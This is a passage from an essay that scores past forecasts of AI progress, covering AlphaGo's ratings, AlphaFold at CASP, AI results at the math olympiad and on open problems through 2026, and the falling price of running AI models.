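| AlphaGo without its two networks | 48 CPUs | 1,457 |
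| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | None | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, spread over many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3,168 |

Brundage was right that hardware could take the same program from amateur to professional strength. With one GPU, AlphaGo was about 250 rating points ahead of Crazy Stone, and with 280 GPUs it was more than 1,200 ahead. But most of that gain came from the first eight GPUs, which fit in a single machine. Going from one machine to 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs added only 250 points. On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

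How much credit hardware deserves therefore depends on the first eight GPUs. Crazy Stone used none, which looks unfair, but the team had given every program the best hardware that it supported. AlphaGo could make use of GPUs because it relied on neural networks, so its advantage came partly from its design. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the one-GPU version had two seconds a move and Crazy Stone had five.)

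A cleaner test is to keep the machine fixed and change the program. When the team removed both neural networks and left only the simulated games, AlphaGo's rating fell by 1,433 points, to well below Crazy Stone's. That drop is almost six times the gain from moving to many machines, so Brundage's argument explains a real part of the jump, but not most of it.

AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui probably depended on the extra machines, and on a single machine the match might have been close. AlphaGo's single-machine rating was slightly below Fan's, which implies a 47% chance of winning each game and only about a 2% chance of winning all five. The version he played had a 79% chance of winning each game and about a 31% chance of winning all five. These figures are approximate because only ten games connect his rating to the programs' ratings.

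Brundage also noted that a new version of Zen, another leading program, had briefly reached 7 dan on the Go server where programs played, one rank above the version that AlphaGo had beaten. That would shrink the lead of AlphaGo's single-machine version from about 960 points to perhaps 730. He wondered, too, how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its large collection of human games. The version that DeepMind announced in October 2017 learned only by playing against itself and was stronger than all its predecessors, so human games were not necessary.

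Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, drew a nearly opposite lesson. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained little new technology yet "broke trends on Go performance". The two views are more compatible than they seem. If most of what AlphaGo needed already existed, outsiders had failed to foresee that somebody would spend enough to combine it. Brundage had heard that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Levy gave much the same reason for his own mistake.

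Hassabis didn't have to guess how hard DeepMind would try, because he ran the company. His forecast was therefore partly a self-set goal.

### A blind contest for protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take years. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), scientists knew the amino-acid sequences of about 180 million proteins but had worked out the structures of only around 170,000. They had been trying for fifty years to calculate the shape from the sequence.

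Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just found or are still working out. Entrants receive the sequences and submit their predictions before anyone publishes the answers. They can't tune their systems to the answers or mark their own work, both of which are problems with many other AI results.

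The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, an assessor lays the predicted shape over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An atom is an ångström or two across.) The score is the average of those four percentages.

Random predictions score around 20. A score of 50 means the overall shape is roughly right, and about 70 means it is accurate. Above 90, even the small details are mostly correct. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said that scientists informally regard about 90 as competitive with experiments.

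### AlQuraishi's forecast and the 2020 result

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, won the free modelling category, which covers proteins with new kinds of shape, by an unusually large margin. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who had entered his own method, tried to work out what this result meant.

He began with the average improvement between the contests of 2012 and 2016. The second-best group in 2018 improved on the previous contest by almost exactly that amount, and AlphaFold by nearly twice as much. If progress continued at AlphaFold's pace, he wrote, the average score would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", and people could then call the problem solved, at least for a protein's overall shape.

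AlQuraishi put little trust in this line. Scores had hardly moved for about ten years before 2012, and he saw no real reason for the new trend to last without "new conceptual breakthroughs". On a stricter version of the score, which rewards fine detail, a solution looked much further away. He also suspected that people were too optimistic after the 2018 contest, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

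DeepMind then made the kind of breakthrough he had thought necessary. The first AlphaFold had relied on a statistical summary of which amino acids mutate together across related proteins, since those that do are probably close to each other. It used this to predict the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then found a shape to fit them. The team redesigned the system for 2020. As far as AlQuraishi could tell from DeepMind's brief presentation, AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the related sequences, repeatedly selected which of them to use, and was trained as a single system, from sequences to finished shape.

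AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in free modelling, the category with the hardest proteins. The second figure is the closer comparison with AlQuraishi's projection of 85, which was an average for free modelling. An average and a median can differ, but AlphaFold 2 reached roughly the projected score two years sooner than he had forecast. For a protein's overall shape, his error was 2020 − 2022, or −2 years.

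His larger mistake was about the details. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he admitted that in 2018 he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. If that means 2028, they came about eight years earlier than he expected. He hadn't published this expectation at the time, so it counts for less than the forecast he did publish. When some people on Twitter quoted his old post to show that he had been right, he replied that he "most certainly had not".

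AlQuraishi had expected protein structure predictions in 2022 to be off by about 4 ångströms, typically. Judging by the next-best group's results in 2020, he thought this would have been about right if not for DeepMind, whose AlphaFold 2 was off by 1.6 ångströms. Similarly, Coulom's estimate for Go might have been reasonable for the small teams whose progress he could see.

When AlQuraishi heard, before the announcement, that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was only about 80. He learned the actual score a few days later and wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

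Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He named no one, though he may be right about what people thought during the years when scores barely improved. But AlQuraishi, in a forecast published after AlphaFold first appeared, expected the advance only two years later than it came.

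### What "solved" covered

CASP's organisers, as well as DeepMind, declared the problem solved for the shapes of single protein chains. AlQuraishi agreed, but spelled out the limits. He judged that AlphaFold 2 could predict the most stable shape of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than nine times in ten, if it had a list of related sequences to work from. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Two were for proteins that may have no well-defined shape, and the other three were for parts of larger complexes, which AlphaFold 2 had not tried to model.

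AlphaFold 2 did not predict how several proteins fit together, the different shapes that one protein can take, or the steps by which a chain folds. DeepMind listed other open questions, including how proteins interact with DNA and small molecules. AlQuraishi expected that most of these problems no longer needed a scientific discovery and could be solved by engineering, though it might be very hard. His main exception was the folding process, which he said might take "5 years, or 10, or 100" to solve.

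In March 2016, around the time of the match with Lee Sedol, Hassabis was confident that DeepMind could solve protein folding. The 2020 result proved him right if he meant predicting a protein's final shape, as most people do, but not if he meant explaining how proteins fold. Under either meaning, his forecast can't be scored for timing because he gave no date, and a success in 2030 would have fitted his words just as well. His confidence is still informative, because DeepMind spent the next four years on the problem, but nobody could have used it to decide when to expect a solution.

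DeepMind was similarly open-ended about medicine, suggesting in its announcement that AlphaFold could help researchers find promising treatments faster, but not naming a year in which a drug designed with AI would enter a clinical trial. CASP checks predictions against known protein structures, whereas a drug has to be safe enough to give to people, which a company can't establish by predicting structures. AlphaFold's success is therefore little reason to trust a forecast date for new medicines.

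### Private evidence and short lead times

When asked in a late 2015 interview with the Royal Society whether he might have a surprise about Go, Hassabis replied that he had to keep quiet for the moment but expected "quite a big surprise" within a few months. American Go E-Journal's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015) reported this on 24 November. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui more than six weeks earlier, in a private match that Scientific American says only a few spectators saw, so his apparent forecast was mostly news he couldn't announce yet.

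Other people who built Go programs had much less information. The day after that report, Kierulf (2015), who had been developing Go software since the 1990s, could say little about Google's work in *Go at Facebook* beyond mentioning the hint. In December Coulom thought it unlikely that Google could so quickly produce a program to beat the top players, but it had done so three months later. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also had a research team working on Go, and in late January 2016 he wrote that it was "getting close". Google revealed its win over Fan Hui the next day, according to The Next Web's *Google trumps Facebook in building AI that can win at Go* (2016). Running an AI company did not help Zuckerberg much because the important evidence was inside Google.

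These forecasters are hard to compare because their lead times differed. In Cambridge, Hassabis was forecasting less than two years ahead, while Coulom was forecasting ten years ahead and had far more room to be too cautious. The difference between their errors, zero and −8 years, therefore exaggerates how much better Hassabis was at forecasting.

A fairer comparison is between people who were judging the same thing at the same time. In February 2015 the sceptics on the forum were considering the same date as Hassabis, and they were wrong. Coulom was also wrong in December, with three months to go. The short lead times limited how many years these forecasts could be off by, but they didn't make outsiders accurate. Hassabis did better largely because he knew how strong DeepMind's program was and how much more work the company planned to put into it.

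That kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. A program that plays like a good amateur in 2015 is useful evidence about 2016 but much weaker evidence about 2025. Hassabis's successful Go forecast gives some reason to believe an AI company's leader about the next year or two, especially on a project the company is already running, but not much reason to believe the same person about the next decade. It is also a single forecast, known only from a listener's account. It was accurate rather than too cautious, and neither Go nor protein structure is a clear case of AI beating a date that DeepMind itself had given.

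## Mathematics, from school contests to open problems

Mathematics, unlike Go and protein structure, provides evidence that people inside an AI company underestimated what it would achieve. In 2025 some OpenAI researchers doubted that the company's system would reach gold-medal standard in the leading school mathematics contest that July, but it did. Sixteen months later, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which hardly anyone had expected so soon.

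### How the olympiad works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Human experts mark each written proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42 points. A correct final answer without a proof earns one point at most.

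Medals depend on how the other contestants do. Roughly the top 8% win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric" for AI, because people and machines struggle with different problems. If a year's problems are relatively easy for AI but hard for the teenagers competing, an AI system can reach gold more easily. Four full solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten contests, while the other seven required five.

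### The odds on a gold medal

The best-known forecasts of an AI gold medal came from two people outside the industry, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had competed in the 2008 olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the forecasts that came out of their November 2021 argument. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano had first guessed below 4%, but doubled his estimate after looking at real problems and medal cut-offs, according to his note on a related prediction market, Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

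Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, which makes the bet easy to score. A forecaster gains one "bit" over a rival by giving twice as much probability to what then happens:

if AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if it did not: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

AI won gold in 2025 and Christiano conceded the point, but the result is only one bit of evidence. He had given gold an 8% chance, and events with that chance happen about one time in twelve. Yudkowsky hadn't said that gold was likely either. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. His rule for choosing the hardest problem picks out problem 6 in 2025, which no system solved.

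A commenter on Christiano's post believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. Nobody polled either group, but if both guesses were right, people working in deep learning were less cautious than academics in AI.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, expected an AI gold medal even later. Their median date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. These dates were too late by 18, 4, 3 and 1 years, respectively.

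In July 2024, just after a Google DeepMind system came close to gold, traders on the market inspired by Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at 69%. Just before the 2025 contest, prediction markets rated gold that year as unlikely, probably because the public models of the time were poor at writing proofs. One contributor to the *Zulip Chat Archive* of the community around Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, was more optimistic about Google's internal model. The contributor expected the best general models to score 8 to 21 points but guessed that Google's model, which went on to score 35, would get 30 or more, probably closer to 42.

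### What OpenAI's own researchers expected

In 2021 Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's work on the olympiad, was a doctoral student outside the AI industry. His adviser had him forecast how well AI would do at mathematics by July 2025. In his post announcing the gold medal, Wei wrote that he had predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems much easier than the olympiad's, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

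Wei made the other forecast, which he recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. In his first week at OpenAI, his colleague Noam Brown asked him when a model would win olympiad gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025".

Some OpenAI researchers still had doubts shortly before the contest. About two months ahead, Brown offered to bet on gold, and another OpenAI researcher told him there was "really no chance". That researcher would gladly have accepted odds of two to one against, which implies a probability below one third, but didn't want to bet against colleagues. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, said that a month or two beforehand the model still seemed to need quite a bit of improvement.

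These are the clearest examples so far of insiders being too cautious about their own company's work. But all three accounts come from a podcast recorded after the win, and a company's success looks more impressive if its own staff had doubted it. None of the doubters named a date, so nobody can calculate a forecast error. OpenAI's insiders also disagreed with each other, and Brown was willing to bet on a gold medal.

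OpenAI's leaders had treated the medal as a distant goal. The interviewer, an investor, remembered seeing it on Sam Altman's slides when he pitched to her firm in 2021 and thinking it seemed far away. After the win, Altman wrote that the medal had been a dream in OpenAI's early days but had not felt "very realistic". Wei said the ideas had started coming together about six months before the win, and the last sprint took a core team of three people a couple of months. Hassabis could forecast well in Go because he knew how much work DeepMind had planned, but Wei could hardly have known in his first week that he would lead such a sprint.

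### From 28 points to 42

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of gold. The main system, AlphaProof, could only do mathematics. It wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean and took up to three days on some problems.

At the 2025 IMO, Google and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold, by solving the first five problems. Both used large language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. IMO graders marked Google's answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI took part unofficially. It hired three former medallists to mark each proof, required them to agree, and published the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on results whose methods were not disclosed in advance, because extra time, hints or submitting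 only the best of several attempts can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist. His objection casts more doubt on OpenAI's result than on the date of the milestone, since Google reached the same score under official marking.

The research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that this gold medal showed little new ability. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, from easy to medium, and the sixth 50, or "brutal", a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the contest could not show where in that range the new models' limit was.

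AI had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025, Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the hardest of the five when allowed several attempts. Epoch AI still saw real progress in reliability, because the new models produced five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission allowed per problem.

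Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, and at least two models solved five. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, usually the two hardest. Both companies' models solved problem 3, so the 5% event happened as worded. But problem 3 was unusually easy that year, and more than 15% of the human contestants solved it. Greg Burnham, an Epoch AI researcher, still admitted that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

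Several systems scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 contest. This supplied much of the evidence that 2025 had lacked, because a perfect score can't depend on a generous medal cut-off or on skipping the hardest problem. Epoch AI may still have been right about 2025, since the models may have gained the missing ability in the months between, but "we didn't learn much" was not a sign that progress had been slow. In early 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had achieved gold on the last olympiad. The contest can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score.

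### Forecasts about research

Many mathematicians doubted that the gold medal meant much for research. An olympiad problem takes a contestant about an hour and a half and has a known answer, whereas a research problem can take years and may turn out to be hopeless. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled that when he arrived at university with an olympiad gold, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. In a comment that Willison reposted in July 2025, Litt answered "Obviously not" to his own question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon.

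Wei was similarly cautious. After the contest, Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked him whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems a year later. These are seven famous problems, chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. He replied that they were "still very far away".

Wei's reason was how long people take to solve each kind of problem. A capable person needs a few seconds for a problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions that had been a standard test for AI about two years earlier. Wei put research problems at around 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem, and said that prize problems had taken whole careers. By the figures in his announcement, AI had moved from tasks of about 0.1 minutes to tasks of about 100 minutes, also a factor of a thousand. If that took two years and the next factor of a thousand took two more, AI would reach ordinary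 research problems in mid-2027 and prize problems some time later.

Other people at OpenAI expected research results sooner. In a June 2025 essay, a month before the gold medal, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". When the medal came, Hsu wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the next year. Her target was clearer than Altman's vague "novel insights", but she hedged more about the date.

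*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a Nature feature published in May 2026, reported that researchers at the companies were much more confident. Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, hoped that "perhaps by 2030" AI and mathematicians could jointly win a Fields Medal, the closest thing mathematics has to a Nobel Prize. He said that published models could then write proofs of three or four pages and that Google's internal models might soon reach ten, but that they could not yet write proofs of a hundred pages. Litt had also become more optimistic. He was relatively unimpressed by AI's results so far, but puzzled that systems with such wide knowledge weren't already making big discoveries.

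### The results of 2026

AI was already starting to make mathematical discoveries. In April Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1966, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier AI solutions to Erdős's problems had mostly reused known techniques, but this one took an approach that surprised specialists. Litt called it "reasonably interesting".

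In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a more important 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a mathematician using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

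Altman's forecast had therefore come true within the year he named, so it was on time rather than too cautious. On a loose enough reading, it was already true before he published it. Epoch AI pointed out before the 2025 olympiad that AlphaEvolve, a Google system, had already produced new results on some research problems by searching for better numerical solutions. Altman presumably had something deeper in mind, but "novel insights" could also describe AlphaEvolve's results. The unit distance result fits the phrase much better, and it also makes Hsu's remark correct.

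The pace then increased. OpenAI's unreleased model Astra solved ten major open problems, and the company estimated that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of an earlier model (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these were about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, and that the company classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

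On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts the AI's explanation at over 250,000 pages. Six months earlier, Luong had thought a hundred pages was beyond Google's models.

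Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast date for a solution was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. The proof therefore came at least 14 years earlier than the July forecast and 9 years earlier than the final one. He warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026. The timeline in Alpöge's letter shows how little warning there was, running from one of OpenAI's announcements on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

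Wei's remark that the prize problems were "very far away" also looks too cautious, though less so given that the interviewer had asked about one year ahead and no prize problem was solved in that year. Williams mentions that OpenAI released a solution to another of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about fourteen months after the olympiad.

Individual successes could still mislead, since companies choose what to announce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) addresses this by starting from a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them, and checking which had been resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. This is much stronger evidence of general progress than 372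 results that a company selected itself.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | July 2021 | AI olympiad gold in 2043 | 2025, error −18 |
| Metaculus crowd | July 2024 | AI olympiad gold in 2026 | 2025, error −1 |
| Alexander Wei, OpenAI | His first week there | Gold in 2025 "really unlikely" | Gold in 2025; too cautious, no date named |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | "Novel insights" likely in 2026 | Met in 2026, error 0 |
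| Sheryl Hsu, OpenAI | July 2025 | New theorems by 2026 would be no surprise | Met in 2026 |
| Alexander Wei, OpenAI | Mid-2025 | Prize problems "very far away" | September and November 2026; too cautious, no date named |
| Metaculus crowd | July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis resolved in the 2040s | 2026, error −14 or more |
| Thang Luong, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Joint Fields Medal "perhaps by 2030" | Not yet due |

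Insiders were sometimes too cautious, but the outside crowd made the largest errors. The insiders who were too cautious, Wei and his sceptical colleague, were researchers talking about hard problems they knew well, while the chief executive's firmer public forecast was right.

### Why checkable answers help

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, has compared mathematics to a game. Mathematics is a closed system, so an AI can set itself problems, test its own proofs and learn from what works, much as AlphaGo's successors learned Go by playing themselves. The AI doesn't need a laboratory, a customer's private records or the local knowledge that Patel thinks most jobs depend on.

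Lean checks proofs automatically, so a proof can run to millions of lines without anyone having to trust the model. Automatic checking also settles forecasts quickly. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on Alpöge's proof and announced the next day that every step was valid, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word for it. By contrast, OpenAI alone judged whether it had built a research intern. Epoch AI has built a collection of open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution.

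Counterexamples are the easiest results to check. Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that nobody was likely to find it by brute force. AI does not appear to have succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, which would have made its record weak evidence of what it can do in the rest of mathematics. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

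The suspicion that AI has been solving neglected problems was partly justified at first. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős's problems, told readers that modern techniques might "clear up many of these more obscure problems". Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that he changed the status of 111 problems to "solved" from the start of 2024 to August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing. The Riemann hypothesis, however, is not a neglected problem, and Yudkowsky argues that people had named it in advance as the one to watch more often than any other.

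Automatic checking is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its developers avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would also work where answers are hard to verify. In May 2026, Luong said that mathematicians could still put "only a handful of problems" into Lean. By October, 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

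### What would count as superhuman

The boldest forecasts about mathematics are the hardest to score, because neither Christian Szegedy nor Hinton specified a test. Szegedy, who worked on AI mathematics at Google before helping to found Elon Musk's company xAI, had long given 2029 as his date for a superhuman AI mathematician, but in 2024 he changed it to 2026. Around the start of 2026, Hinton predicted that AI would become much better than people at mathematics, maybe within the next ten years or so.

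Szegedy can claim success if the test is solving open problems. In his opening line, djbinder calls frontier AI systems "superhuman" at this. That claim has good support, since the systems solved 32 major problems in six months, while the previous record for the whole mathematics profession was four in a year.

If the AI has to work alone, the answer is less clear. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but he had chosen the approach and guided Claude to the right starting point. His letter doesn't show whether Claude could have got there without him. Some of the 32 results likewise came from people who relied heavily on AI. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, expected in May that, for a while, people would still choose which problems to study.

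Some mathematicians would reject both tests. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves. A quarter of a million pages that nobody has absorbed don't yet provide much of either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more hopeful about the October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the new ideas in all 372 papers, but they would have to understand those ideas first.

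Luong's hope is at least easy to check, because a committee awards the Fields Medal. It gives the medal only every four years, and the next award after 2026 is in 2030. Leech and colleagues describe at least three of OpenAI's October results as Fields Medal level, so AI may already have done work good enough for the prize. The committee could still decline to honour a mathematician whose AI did most of the work.

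Hinton's forecast is a deadline, so it remains unresolved until the mid-2030s unless people agree sooner that AI has met it. Szegedy originally forecast that AI would reach his target in 2029, then changed the date to 2026. If the 2026 forecast counts as correct, the original was three years too late.

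## The falling price of running AI models

In February 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast that any given level of AI would keep getting about ten times cheaper every year. Unlike the forecasts about Go, proteins and mathematics, this one specified a rate instead of a date. It has been roughly right for the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. The average price across all models on sale has fallen much more slowly, and the cost of using the very best models has risen.

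### A forecast of a rate

AI companies train a model once and then run it every time a customer sends a request. Running the model is called inference, and companies charge for it by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They quote prices per million tokens, usually with a higher price for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text the customer sends). *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 article on competition between AI companies, gives GPT-4's prices as $30 for input and $60 for output.

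In his essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6 times a year. He was describing a past trend, but he also discussed what would happen if it continued, which makes this a conditional forecast.

Altman forecast a yearly rate, so to measure his error in time, we can calculate how many years prices take to fall tenfold, which is 1 / log₁₀(annual factor). If prices fall fivefold a year, a tenfold fall takes 1.43 years, or about 17 months, which is five months later than he forecast. If they fall thirteenfold a year, it happens about a month early. Small differences in the rate also compound. After three years, Altman's tenfold yearly rate makes AI 1,000 times cheaper, while a fivefold rate makes it only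 125 times cheaper.

Altman's forecast was in line with past price declines. In 2024 the investment firm a16z had looked for the cheapest model that could score 42 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was a small Llama model at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year.

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman imagined a much slower fall in prices, with housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years, a factor of only 1.4 a year. He was writing about what AI might do to the price of other things, and the rate would have been far too cautious for AI itself. At that rate, GPT-3's $60 price would have fallen to about $22 by October 2024, when customers could buy a better model for $0.07.

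### How to price a fixed ability

Prices per token aren't very useful for comparing models unless the tokens are equally good. The usual solution is to compare the price of reaching the same level of ability, whichever model is used. METR (2026) calls this "expenditure at fixed score", meaning the least a customer can spend to reach a chosen score. It has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score, so an ability can't be priced until at least one model has it.

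Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). For each benchmark, the researchers chose a fixed score, such as GPT-4's. They went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices and calculated the yearly decline from its slope.

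These are the prices for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 |
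| December 2024 | Phi 4 (Microsoft) | $0.12 |

The first price combines GPT-4's two list prices, counting three input tokens for every output token: (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50. From the first row to the last is 1.75 years, so:

annual factor = (old price / new price)^(1 / years) = (37.50 / 0.12)^(1 / 1.75) ≈ 27

Epoch AI's line through all six prices gives a steeper fall, 40 times a year, because so much of the drop came in early 2024. The choice of test affects the result even more. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%, and 33% is easy to reach. GPT-4's score of 86% on MMLU is harder to match. The cheapest model that matched it cost $0.18 in February 2025, and the same formula gives a fall of about 17 times a year.

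Every model in the table after GPT-4 Turbo comes from a company other than OpenAI. Altman could cut OpenAI's prices, but he couldn't have produced this trend alone, so his forecast is less of a self-set goal than OpenAI's target of building a research intern.

As an example, Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4o cost $7.50, only a fifth of GPT-4's price. The 150-fold figure fits a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, which cost $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4. The annual fall from GPT-4's price is a factor of 4 using GPT-4o and 40 using GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4 on science questions and coding, and human judges preferred its answers, but it scored lower on MMLU. Whether it offered "a given level of AI" therefore depends on the test.

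### From ninefold to 900-fold

Across all its benchmarks and score levels, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. Taken at face value, these figures would put Altman's tenfold rate close to the slowest measured.

The slowest price declines were for abilities at about the level of GPT-3.5, which had been on the market longest. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, but it covers only four models and seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold annual figure assumes that prices would keep falling at that speed for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last.

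The researchers also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. These models use so many tokens that comparing them with others on price per token would be misleading. By 2026 they were too important to ignore, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) conceded that the earlier estimate "isn’t ideal evidence". Companies could probably also distort the estimate too easily, by tuning small models to well-known benchmarks or letting test questions slip into the training data.

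### Price per token and cost per task

The price a customer pays for a finished task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. These two factors can move in opposite directions.

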